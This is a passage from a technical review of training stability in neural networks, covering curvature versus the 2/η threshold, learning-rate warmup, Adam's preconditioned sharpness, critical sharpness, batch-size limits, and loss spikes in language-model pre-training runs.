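Most measurements at the edge of stability come from small networks that trained successfully. Researchers also need failed runs to judge whether curvature predicts failure. Gilmer and colleagues trained standard image and language networks at many learning rates, some far too high, and measured λmax in both the successful and the diverging runs.

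### Curvature in successful and failed runs

They trained WideResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and six-layer Transformers on English text and on translation. They also varied the normalisation layers and the starting weights. All the main runs used SGD with momentum and batches of 512 to 2,048 examples. They usually estimated λmax with 40 to 45 Lanczos steps, but one ResNet-50 needed 200 because its largest eigenvalues were very close together.

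They compared λmax with 2/η at the start of each run and again during training. For a run that diverged, the second reading was the last one before the loss became NaN. On every dataset, λmax in the successful runs was at or below 2/η, or fluctuated just above it. In the diverging runs, λmax was above 2/η shortly before they failed.

Experiments that changed the curvature before training give stronger evidence that curvature causes divergence than measurements taken just before a run fails, because a run that is already diverging may have jumped into a steeper region. A WideResNet without batch normalisation started with higher curvature than one with it, and diverged at a learning rate of 0.1. Multiplying all its starting weights by 1.5 raised the initial curvature further, and it then diverged at learning rates above 0.01. Changing the starting weights to lower the curvature allowed higher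 learning rates. In ResNet-50, moving the activation functions to the start of each block raised the initial curvature. That version diverged at learning rates above 0.5, while the usual version trained at rates as high as 10.

The 2/η threshold is only approximate here. With a momentum of 0.9, which several of these networks used, the full-batch threshold is above 2/η for ordinary momentum and below it for Nesterov momentum. Small batches also lower the level at which λmax settles. For a WideResNet without batch normalisation, Gilmer and colleagues found that λmax stayed well below 2/η with batches of 32 and came close to it with batches of 2,048. In the 2022 version of their paper, they call 2/η a simplified and potentially loose bound. Andreyev and colleagues report that networks with Nesterov momentum typically reach their large-batch behaviour at much smaller batch sizes than networks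 with ordinary momentum. A λmax below 2/η therefore does not guarantee stable training, particularly with small batches.

### Why a reading at the start can mislead

Some networks diverged even though their curvature started below 2/η. These included Transformers with two different placements of layer normalisation, and a WideResNet whose initial weights had been adjusted to give very low curvature. In each case the curvature rose quickly in the first updates. The WideResNet crossed 2/η and diverged at around update 90.

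Other networks started with sharpness above 2/η and still trained, after a brief rise in the loss much like the catapult that Lewkowycz and colleagues described. Networks that started further above the threshold were more likely to diverge.

Initial curvature was misleading in a different way for DenseNets, where it would have favoured the wrong design. In a variant with altered pooling layers, the networks with batch normalisation started with higher curvature than those without it, and some diverged at lower learning rates. With warmup, however, the normalised networks trained at learning rates above 0.1, where the others diverged with or without warmup.

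Initial curvature is a weak indicator because λmax can rise or fall within a few updates, and the threshold 2/η changes whenever the schedule changes the learning rate. For example, if η stays at 0.1, the threshold is 20. If λmax starts at 5 and grows by 10% per update, it crosses that threshold after 15 updates.

Readings can detect such a rise if they are frequent enough. Measuring every 25 updates would give three readings after the start and before a failure at update 90. The WideResNet without batch normalisation diverged within three updates at a learning rate of 0.1, too soon for any later reading, so the high initial reading was the only warning.

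### How warmup leads to flatter regions

Gilmer and colleagues successfully trained the same WideResNet at a peak learning rate of 0.1 when they raised the rate from zero over 1,000 updates. The traditional advice to choose a learning rate that suits the measured curvature would have ruled out 0.1 for this network. Warmup works because the curvature also adapts to the learning rate.

Gilmer and colleagues observe that a run diverges if the learning rate is far above 2/λmax, but if the rate is only slightly above it, training is unstable only until the weights reach a region with lower curvature. They argue that warmup helps because raising the rate gradually keeps any excess small, so each instability moves the weights somewhere flatter instead of ending the run.

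In the WideResNet example, the threshold 2/η falls from 200 at update 100 to 40 at update 500 and 20 at update 1,000. In several networks, λmax stayed close to this falling threshold for much of the warmup, and fell more slowly when the warmup was longer. This is good evidence that the schedule controls the curvature. However, the translation models still diverged with 400 and 4,000 warmup updates. A standard ResNet-50 and a WideResNet with batch normalisation gained nothing from warmup, because their curvature was already low at the learning rates tested.

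Curvature can also fall without any instability. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) distinguishes networks whose λmax tends to rise early in training from those whose λmax tends to fall. If λmax tends to rise, it meets the falling threshold early, and the run goes through repeated small catapults until warmup ends. If λmax tends to fall, a long warmup gives it time to do so before the learning rate is high enough to cause instability, so the catapults come later and are smaller. With a very long warmup, they may not be needed.

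Kalra and Barkeshli trained WideResNets on image datasets with different combinations of target learning rate and warmup length. Longer warmups allowed higher target rates. Away from the rates that caused divergence, test accuracy depended mainly on the target rate and only slightly on warmup length. Networks that started in sharp regions needed warmup to reach their best accuracy, but those that started in flat regions did not. These results support the idea that warmup helps by making high learning rates usable, but they do not show that lower curvature improves accuracy, because a higher learning rate changes much else besides curvature.

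Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, suggest why curvature might fall by itself. They prove for several simple networks that λmax is at most a constant plus a multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. If the bound is 10 + 20 × gap, it falls from 100 to 20 as the gap shrinks from 4.5 to 0.5. The largest learning rate that the bound guarantees to be stable then rises from 0.02 to 0.1, as in a warmup. Early in training, their curvature estimates for ResNet-50, a small vision transformer and language models fell roughly linearly with the loss. A schedule based on this bound, with one parameter to tune, matched a tuned linear warmup. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a related bound.

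Warmup can help even if the curvature never changes. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 19.9 and the peak learning rate is 0.1. Each update at the peak rate multiplies the displacement by −0.99, which is stable but removes only 2% of the loss in that direction. When warmup passes through a rate of 0.05, one update removes almost all of it. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) uses this effect to explain why language models often reached their lowest loss with a much longer warmup than they needed to avoid failure. The shortest warmup that avoided failure was longer for higher peak rates, smaller batches and larger models. Because warmup does more than prevent instability, the best warmup length is a poor measure of how unstable a network is.

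### Warmup compared with better starting weights

If warmup works by lowering curvature, starting in a flatter region should give a similar benefit. Gilmer and colleagues compared warmup with three initialisation methods. MetaInit adjusts the starting weights so that the gradient changes little after a step, GradInit rescales each layer's weights so that the first step lowers the loss as much as possible, and Fixup shrinks certain weights in networks with skip connections. They also compared a Transformer with and without layer normalisation.

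| Network | Warmup or gradient clipping | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, no batch normalisation | 97.2% | 97.1% (MetaInit) |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no batch normalisation | 76.2% | 76.0% (MetaInit), 76.0% (Fixup), 76.2% (GradInit) |
| DenseNet on CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 94.85% (GradInit) |
| Transformer for translation, no layer normalisation | 27.10 | 27.01 (layer normalisation) |

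The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human translations. The DenseNet used gradient clipping, which also shortens steps where the loss is steep. The ResNet-50 used both clipping and warmup.

These differences are too small to rank the methods, and the results for the initialisation methods come from the papers that introduced them, but warmup or clipping can do about as well. The DenseNet result also shows how poorly chosen clipping can make a baseline unfairly weak. The GradInit paper reported 93.97% accuracy for ordinary starting weights with gradients clipped to a norm of 1. Typical gradient norms were about 5, so clipping cut the effective learning rate to about a fifth. Raising the limit to 6 closed most of the gap.

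Warmup alone was not enough to train the Transformer without layer normalisation. Its initial gradients had a norm of about 10²⁰, and it could not train until Gilmer and colleagues reduced its initial weights to a quarter of their usual size.

Good starting weights affected λmax only briefly. A DenseNet initialised with GradInit started with λmax well below 2/η, but within a few updates its curvature was almost the same as that of the network trained with warmup and clipping. After 3,000 updates, even the quantity that MetaInit minimises depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Gilmer and colleagues note that initialisation might still have lasting effects on the smaller eigenvalues, which they did not examine.

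### Stability with Adam

Adam gives each weight its own step size, so λmax alone does not determine whether training is stable. The relevant measure is *preconditioned sharpness*, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian rescaled by these step sizes. If a weight has a curvature of 100 and Adam divides its steps by 0.01, the preconditioned curvature is 10,000.

In an appendix, Gilmer and colleagues report training three Transformers with Adam and different warmup lengths. Training became unstable exactly when preconditioned sharpness crossed about 40/η, where η is the learning rate, a threshold they fitted to the data. Kalra and Barkeshli put the late-training threshold at 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), where β₁ is Adam's momentum coefficient. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η, close to the fitted value.

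Preconditioned sharpness is often high at the start of training, even where λmax is low, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, and some gradients are close to zero at first. Kalra and Barkeshli found starting values of about 100,000 to 1,000,000 in fully connected networks, above the threshold of 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. The resulting jumps in the loss produce large gradients. These stay in Adam's running average of squared gradients, so its steps can remain too small long after the jump.

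Their remedy, GI-Adam, starts Adam's running average of squared gradients at the first squared gradient instead of at zero. This acts as a built-in warmup, which with the usual settings multiplies the learning rate by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) at update t, or about 0.03 at the first update, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. GI-Adam lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness, and the networks then trained at higher learning rates than with ordinary Adam.

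Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, tried to lower the curvature directly by adding layers gradually. They began with half of a Transformer's layers switched off and turned them on after the learning rate had peaked. A 16-layer model with a billion weights trained this way without learning-rate warmup did as well as an ordinary model trained with warmup. Deeper networks had higher curvature in their experiments, so the result supports the curvature account, although a shallower network also differs in other ways. They tracked curvature by starting each power iteration from the previous update's eigenvector, which reduced the work to about five Hessian-vector products. This still takes about ten backpropagation passes, compared with one for an ordinary update.

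### Curvature as a limit on batch-size scaling

A larger batch reduces the number of updates only if the learning rate can rise too, as in the linear scaling rule. Gilmer and colleagues therefore expected high curvature to limit the benefit of large batches. They tested this with three WideResNets:

- **Low curvature:** with batch normalisation.
- **Medium curvature:** without batch normalisation.
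- **High curvature:** without batch normalisation, and with the starting weights multiplied by 1.5.

They trained each network with batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, doubling each time, and with learning rates from 0.001 to 1. For each batch size they recorded the fewest updates needed to reach 85% validation accuracy and the learning rate that achieved this.

The low-curvature network's training speed and best learning rate both rose almost in proportion to the batch size. The high-curvature network needed nearly as many updates with large batches as with small ones. Its best learning rate stayed at around 0.003 and was almost always the highest rate at which training did not diverge.

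An example with two directions shows how one steep direction can have this effect. Suppose the loss falls mainly along a gentle direction with a curvature of 1 and an average slope of 1, and the slope has a standard deviation of 100 between examples. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the best learning rate for this direction is 1/(1 + 10,000/B), or 0.003 at a batch size of B = 32 and 0.29 at B = 4,096. Adding a steep direction with curvature λmax makes training unstable at learning rates above 2/λmax. If λmax is 20, the learning rate can rise to 0.1, and the larger batch gives about 50 times as much progress per update as the smaller one. If λmax is 667, the learning rate cannot exceed 0.003, and the larger batch gives less than twice as much.

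Theory for simpler models gives the same kind of ceiling. For least-squares regression, *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) uses a learning-rate stability limit of 2B/(S + L(B − 1)), where B is the batch size, S is the sum of the curvatures in all directions and L is the largest curvature. If S is 1,000 and L is 10, the limit is 0.002 for single examples, 0.10 for batches of 100 and 0.18 for batches of 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.2. If a scaling rule raises the learning rate too far past the limit, larger batches need more updates instead of fewer. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) also finds a ceiling set by curvature, and finds that large batches help for longer when the curvature is spread over many directions than when it is concentrated in a few.

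The WideResNet experiment suggests a simple way to diagnose curvature problems without computing the Hessian. If the best of several learning rates is close to the highest that does not diverge, curvature is probably limiting the speed of training. In that case, Gilmer and colleagues suggest trying warmup or better starting weights. The test is most informative when repeated at several batch sizes, as they did, because Kalra and Barkeshli found that the best learning rates for SGD are often near the point of divergence anyway. With Adam, accuracy fell well before training failed, so the test could miss a curvature problem.

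The experiment measured how quickly networks reached a fixed accuracy, not how accurate they could become. It is strong evidence that high curvature can slow large-batch training, since the medium- and high-curvature networks differed only in the scale of their starting weights. This slowdown could also explain part of the large-batch gap. If training stops after a fixed number of epochs, a network that cannot use a higher learning rate may not have finished learning, which would reduce its accuracy even if flat solutions were no better than sharp ones.

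### Setting the learning rate from measured curvature

Cohen and colleagues found that a rule for keeping the learning rate safely below 2/λmax did worse than a constant rate. Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Stepping on the Edge*. In full-batch training with two classical methods that choose each step to lower the loss, the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude while λmax rose, and their product stayed just below 2.

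Self-stabilisation explains this. A method that always stays below the threshold damps the oscillation that would otherwise push λmax down, so λmax keeps rising. The method then has to reduce the learning rate again, which makes training very slow.

Roulet and colleagues instead designed a rule called Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT), which aims for the threshold. For plain gradient descent with gradient g and Hessian H, it sets

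η = s × (g · g)/(g · Hg)

With s = 1, the step lowers a quadratic approximation of the loss as much as possible. With s = 2, the step goes as far as it can without raising that approximation. Suppose the slope is 1 in a direction with a curvature of 100, and 3 in a direction with a curvature of 1. Then g · g = 10 and g · Hg = 109, so s = 2 gives a learning rate of 0.18, although 2/λmax is only 0.02. This step greatly enlarges the slope in the high-curvature direction, so the next learning rate drops to about 0.02. The rule therefore allows the oscillations that hold curvature down.

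In full-batch training, s = 2 generally matched or beat a carefully tuned constant learning rate, and always beat s = 1. Setting s = 2.0625 was usually slightly better, while s = 2.5 generally led to divergence. The learning rate rose early in training without any schedule, much as in warmup. The gains were much smaller with mini-batches. The best s grew with batch size up to a point, and at some batch sizes s = 1 was better than s = 2. A single batch can give a poor estimate of the full loss's curvature, so the method does not yet replace tuning in ordinary training.

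Kalra and Barkeshli use curvature only to choose the learning rate at which warmup starts. They double a trial rate until the next update would raise the loss, then use bisection to find the critical rate at which this begins. The search takes about ten loss evaluations, which use about as much compute as five updates. If the critical rate is 0.03 and the target is 0.1, starting a 1,000-update warmup at 0.03 saves 300 updates, or about 295 after subtracting the search. The method does not work if the loss never jumps at the start, as happened with Transformers trained by SGD.

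They also tried repeating the search during training. They raise the learning rate to just above the critical value, let the loss jump and recover, and search again from the new weights, repeating this until the rate reaches its target. This removes the need to choose a warmup length, but the user must still decide how large a jump to allow. They describe the results as preliminary. Kalra and colleagues later developed the search into their measure of critical sharpness.

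## Observations of language-model pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Kalra and colleagues note that most curvature studies stop at networks of about ten million weights, while language models can have billions. Few teams can afford to repeat a large run with one setting changed, so the evidence at full scale comes mostly from watching a handful of runs, and the controlled experiments use smaller models.

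### Preconditioned sharpness and Adam's threshold

Power iteration and Lanczos need Hessian-vector products, which usually means differentiating the gradient. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention typically does not support this second differentiation. The solver may also need hundreds of products and can fail to converge. Granziol and Juarev avoided the second differentiation, but their method still takes minutes per measurement on a large model. That is fast enough for a few saved checkpoints but too slow for following a run closely.

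λmax also ignores the separate step sizes that Adam gives each weight. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 for one weight, whose gradients are typically about 1, and a curvature of 1 for another, whose gradients are typically about 0.0001. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so the preconditioned curvatures are 100 and 10,000. The second weight becomes unstable first, although the loss is much flatter in its direction.

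Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold for preconditioned sharpness when training also uses weight decay of strength γ. In plain gradient descent, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each update, where η is the learning rate. A displacement along a direction with curvature λ then changes by a factor of 1 − η(λ + γ), which falls below −1 when λ exceeds 2/η − γ. For Adam with momentum coefficient β₁, the threshold is

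(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The last factor arises because, at the threshold, the gradient along the steepest direction changes sign at every update. With β₁ = 0.9, Adam's running average of these alternating gradients is 1/19 of their size, so the curvature can be 19 times as high before training becomes unstable. At η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 126,700, and removing weight decay would raise it by only 2. The formula assumes the same loss and step sizes at every update, so it is only a guide for mini-batch training.

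### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid computing eigenvalues by testing how far the weights can move in the optimiser's update direction, Δ, before the loss rises. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η at which L(w − ηΔ) is higher than L(w), and critical sharpness is 2/η_c. To find η_c, they adapted the search that Kalra and Barkeshli had used to choose a starting learning rate for warmup. Their version starts from the previous estimate of η_c and doubles or halves the rate until the loss crosses L(w). It then bisects the range until the lower end is within 1/16 of the upper end, and takes the midpoint as the estimate.

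If η_c is 0.00037 and the guess is 0.0003, the loss falls at 0.0003 and rises at 0.0006. Four more trials narrow the range to between 0.000356 and 0.000375, which gives a critical sharpness of about 5,470, against an exact value of 5,405. The search takes six forward passes, which compute the loss without its gradient. Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six, though the first search takes longer if the guess is poor.

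*Directional sharpness* is the counterpart of critical sharpness on a quadratic loss. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, a step of ηΔ changes the loss by −ηΔ·g + ½η²Δ·HΔ. The change is zero at η = 2/λ_dir, where

λ_dir = (Δ·HΔ)/(Δ·g)

For plain gradient descent, Roulet and colleagues' tuning rule with s = 2 sets the learning rate to 2/λ_dir. For this optimiser, λ_dir is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared slope along each eigenvector, so it never exceeds λmax. In the two-direction example used to explain the rule, λ_dir is 10.9 and λmax is 100.

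Kalra and colleagues compared λmax, critical sharpness and directional sharpness on a four-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.03. In full-batch training, λmax rose steadily to the threshold of 67, while the other two stayed nearly constant and then jumped to it. The gradient probably had only a small component along the sharpest direction until the weights began to oscillate there. Critical sharpness would therefore have given less warning than λmax. With batches of 500 and 5,000, all three rose gradually from the start.

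### Curvature in a seven-billion-weight model

Kalra and colleagues first tested critical sharpness on Transformers with about 100 million weights, trained on web text with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and about a million tokens per update. They used three peak learning rates, each with a warmup, a constant phase and a final decay. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold during the constant phase and rose as the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same course but stayed below the threshold in the constant phase. The curvature settled at a different level for each learning rate, which is controlled evidence that the learning rate limits curvature in language models too.

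They then studied OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. During pre-training on four trillion tokens, the learning rate rose for 2,000 updates and then fell gradually towards a tenth of its peak. The learning rate then fell to zero during a second stage of 50 billion tokens, called mid-training. Critical sharpness dropped rapidly at the start of pre-training, then rose for the rest of that stage and throughout mid-training.

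Edge-of-stability theory predicts the later rise in sharpness, because the stability threshold goes up as the learning rate comes down. But the observation comes from a single model, OLMo-2 7B, whose learning rate fell as training progressed. Without a matching run at a constant learning rate, it is unclear whether the lower rate or the additional training caused the rise.

Kalra and colleagues did not have Adam's running averages for OLMo-2, so they approximated them by processing 100 updates' worth of batches without changing the weights, then averaged critical sharpness over the next 100. They also used batches of about 65,000 tokens, compared with about four million in the original run. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which change Adam's step sizes. The results are therefore better evidence of the trend than of how close the original run came to instability.

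### Using curvature to choose a data mixture

Further training on a specialised subject can make a language model worse at what it learned in pre-training, so developers mix in some of the original data. Kalra and colleagues used a variant of critical sharpness to choose how much. They computed an update from the mixture and searched for the learning rate at which that update starts to raise the loss on another dataset. *Relative critical sharpness* is 2 divided by this rate, so a high value means even a small step raises the loss on the other dataset.

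One experiment started from the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B and mixed its pre-training text with mathematics in varying proportions. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the pre-training text than for the other tasks. When it was almost all pre-training text, the values for the mathematics and general-knowledge tests rose. The curves crossed when pre-training text made up about 70% of the mixture, which allows the largest learning rate before any of the losses rises.

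Kalra and colleagues tested this by training the model on a billion tokens at different shares of pre-training text and different learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were highest with little pre-training text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered scores on MMLU, which covers many subjects. The best compromise was a share of about 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.00003. The check is useful because the curvature measurements involved no training, but it covers only one model and two benchmarks, and the best compromise depends on the weight given to each benchmark. For the full OLMo-2 mid-training mixture, the same method gives a predicted best share of 0.6, compared with the 0.47 that its developers used, but Kalra and colleagues did not test that prediction.

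### Warmup and batch size in smaller language models

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues changed one training setting at a time, mainly in models with 93 million and 170 million weights. They first cut the warmup to 16 updates and trained with batches of 7.8 million tokens at peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every run the loss stopped falling around the end of warmup, and higher learning rates gave larger spikes.

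The top Hessian eigenvalues were high after the first update and then dropped sharply. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a short warmup raises the learning rate while the landscape is still too sharp for it. The warmup length that gave the lowest validation loss grew in proportion to the peak learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.004. That length was about 1,000 updates at both 0.004 and 0.008.

Spikes also appeared with Muon, a different optimiser, so they do not depend on how Adam starts up. They became less likely with longer warmups and were even larger with small batches and no warmup. These results come from controlled experiments on warmup, as do those of Gilmer and colleagues on other networks. The evidence that curvature explains these results is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues' stability condition uses preconditioned sharpness, but they tracked the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian.

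They then trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 updates at a constant learning rate of about 0.001, with batches from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches ended in narrower, deeper basins with lower validation loss. The flattest solution therefore had the highest validation loss, the opposite of what Keskar and colleagues found. But every run had the same number of updates, so the run with the largest batch used about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest used about 10 billion. For the same number of tokens, smaller batches reached a lower loss.

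To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues use a drift-and-noise model like Smith and Le's, with noise of strength τ proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the long run, the weights are most likely to be in the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) log det H

Here L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is larger for narrow basins. Suppose a narrow basin has L = 2.00 and log det H = 10, and a wide one has L = 2.05 and log det H = 0. At τ = 0.002, F is 2.01 for the narrow basin and 2.05 for the wide one, so training favours the narrow basin. At τ = 0.05, F is 2.25 for the narrow basin and still 2.05 for the wide one, so training favours the wide basin.

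If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, making the batch 16 times larger should have the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 16. Zhou and colleagues tried both partway through training, along with a third change that made the batch 4 times larger and divided the learning rate by 4. All three gave nearly the same validation loss. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a clearly different result. This is good evidence that noise controls the loss late in training. The experiment does not test the theory's claim about basin width, because lower noise can reduce the loss within a single basin.

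### Does curvature rise or fall?

Zhou and colleagues found that curvature falls early in training, which they describe as contrary to progressive sharpening. Kalra and colleagues also found an early fall, but they report progressive sharpening in a much larger model. The results therefore differ mainly in what happens after the early fall.

| | Kalra and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | Zhou and colleagues |
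|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after warmup | falls | constant |
| Measure | critical sharpness along Adam's update | Hessian eigenvalues, and loss along a random direction |
| Early training | curvature falls | curvature falls |
| Later training | curvature rises | depends on batch size |
| Evidence | checkpoints of one model | runs that differ in one setting |

The learning-rate schedules could explain much of the difference. A falling rate lets curvature rise, while a constant rate holds it down once it reaches the threshold. Kalra and colleagues saw both effects in their models with 100 million weights.

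The measures differ too, since ordinary Hessian curvature can fall while Adam moves closer to instability. For example, if a weight's curvature falls from 100 to 50 while its typical gradient falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its preconditioned curvature rises from 10,000 to 50,000. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the loss along the same random direction throughout training, without rescaling it to the size of the weights. Li and colleagues showed that larger weights make a basin look wider in such plots, so growing weights could account for some of the apparent widening.

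### Curvature and loss spikes

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss spikes can occur even when curvature is constant. On the loss ½x², whose curvature is always 1, plain gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked at much smaller rates.

Adam divides each step by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. As x approaches the minimum, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective learning rate η/√v grows. Each spike began when this rate reached about 38, the threshold 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) for β₁ = 0.9.

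This instability becomes a spike because v responds slowly. Adam updates v by keeping a share β₂ of its old value and adding a share 1 − β₂ of the new squared gradient. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at update 782. The gradients then grew, but v kept shrinking until update 845 because the squared gradients were still smaller than v. Over those 63 updates, the preconditioned curvature could rise by a further 37%. When Bai and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v kept up with the gradients, and the loss only oscillated slightly.

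They also looked for a measure that identifies when the loss spikes. For Adam, they used the curvature along the gradient g, g·Ĥg/(g·g), where Ĥ is the Hessian adjusted for Adam's step sizes and momentum. Because Ĥ already includes the momentum factor, the threshold is 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a two-layer network trained on a 50-dimensional function, the top eigenvalue of Ĥ crossed the threshold at update 179, but the loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient crossed it at update 184. The top eigenvalue gave an earlier warning, but it can cross the threshold without a spike.

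In a Transformer with about ten million weights, the curvature along the gradient direction was too noisy across batches to predict loss spikes precisely. Bai and colleagues therefore took the lowest of its values at the previous, current and next updates. This smoothed measure exceeded 2/η at all seven loss spikes in the run. The result is weaker evidence that the measure can forecast spikes, because it uses a value from after the update in question. Under a quadratic approximation, exceeding 2/η also means that the next step along the gradient will raise the loss, so the measure comes close to detecting the spike itself.

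Their interventions are stronger evidence that preconditioned sharpness causes some spikes, because they change Adam's step sizes without altering the loss function. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 reduced spikes in the Transformer, and lower values also made spikes less frequent in a model with 187 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Raising ε, a constant that Adam adds to the denominator of each step, removed a spike in the two-layer network. However, most of the curvature measurements used full-batch gradients, and the proofs cover only a loss with one weight.

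### Spikes with other causes

Low-precision arithmetic can also make training fail. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that appear normal for a long time and then diverge permanently. In these runs, Adam gradually raises the logits, the model's raw scores. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds numbers between 128 and 256 to the nearest whole number, so logits of 200.0 and 200.4 both become 200, while 2.0 and 2.4 remain distinct.

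Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights and changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs that stored and computed this layer in 16 bits failed first. Runs that stored it in 32 bits but computed in 16 failed later, and runs that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable with all five random seeds. The logits grew in every case. This controlled comparison shows that rounding error can cause divergence, and rounding error can grow without any change in curvature. However, the runs used very high learning rates and about 28 times the number of tokens usually considered efficient for models of this size, so the problem may be rarer in ordinary training.

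Unusual tokens can set off shorter spikes. Excluding the highest-loss tokens from the training loss, even just 0.2% of all tokens, removed the visible spikes but slowed learning. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. The data can therefore trigger a spike, but whether the model is vulnerable depends on its weights or the optimiser's state.

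Attention scores can also grow too large. Developers often prevent this with QK-Norm, which normalises the vectors that a Transformer compares to compute the scores. Chen and colleagues used QK-Norm in every run to exclude this cause of instability, so their experiments do not measure how common it is.

### What teams monitor in large runs

*K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on a model with 70 billion parameters, describes tracking loss spikes and the sizes of the gradient and weights. The team counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. Most spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. The team let training continue through narrow spikes and returned to an earlier checkpoint only after wide ones, which sometimes reduced performance on later tests.

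*K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on six newer models, uses the same definition of a spike. For the largest model, an automatic monitor checked only the training loss, every 30 minutes, and restarted training from a checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten consecutive updates. The table shows the spikes in each pre-training run, including those in stretches of training that the team later discarded. The team trained the largest model in two phases on different data mixtures.

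| Weights | Learning rate after warmup | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share in first 40% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | falls | 65 | 2 | 91% |
| 3.7 billion | constant | 225 | 1 | 46% |
| 7 billion | constant | 403 | 106 | 43% |
| 32 billion | constant | 100 | 5 | 52% |
| 36 billion (sparse) | constant | 30 | 3 | 67% |
| 375 billion (sparse), phase 1 | constant | 83 | 184 | 49% |
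| 375 billion (sparse), phase 2 | constant | 71 | 38 | 62% |

The team suggests that spikes continued late into most runs because the learning rate stayed at its peak. This fits the idea that a lower learning rate makes training more stable, but only one run had a falling rate, and that model was also the smallest and was trained on the fewest tokens.

The models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights were trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller had 226 spikes and the larger had 33. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights also shared their batches, and had 509 and 105 spikes respectively, although the smaller one used twice the learning rate. The data alone therefore cannot explain the number of spikes. All six models used a β₂ of 0.95, so a value well below Adam's usual 0.999 does not prevent spikes.

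The gradient norm gave little warning of spikes in the 375-billion-weight model. The team estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in the preceding ten updates almost doubled the odds of a spike, but that rises 11 to 100 updates before had no measurable effect. A rise in those last ten updates may already be part of the spike. Bai and colleagues often saw the gradients of some layers become unusually small before a spike, which could easily go unnoticed in a single norm for the whole model.

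In one episode, this model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near update 199,555, and the team restarted from update 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached update 199,538, five spiked there or within a few updates. A restart from update 196,000 then passed the same point without a spike. If that restart used the same batches, small differences in the weights and in Adam's running averages determined whether those batches caused a spike. More spikes followed, and the team restarted more than forty times from update 200,500 before going back to update 200,000.

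Neither K2 report includes curvature measurements, so their spike records cannot show whether preconditioned or critical sharpness would have given an earlier warning. Measuring critical sharpness once takes about as much computation as two updates, so measuring it every 100 updates would add about 2%. But half the spikes in the first phase of the 375-billion-weight run lasted four updates or fewer, so measurements that far apart would help only if curvature started to rise well before the loss did.
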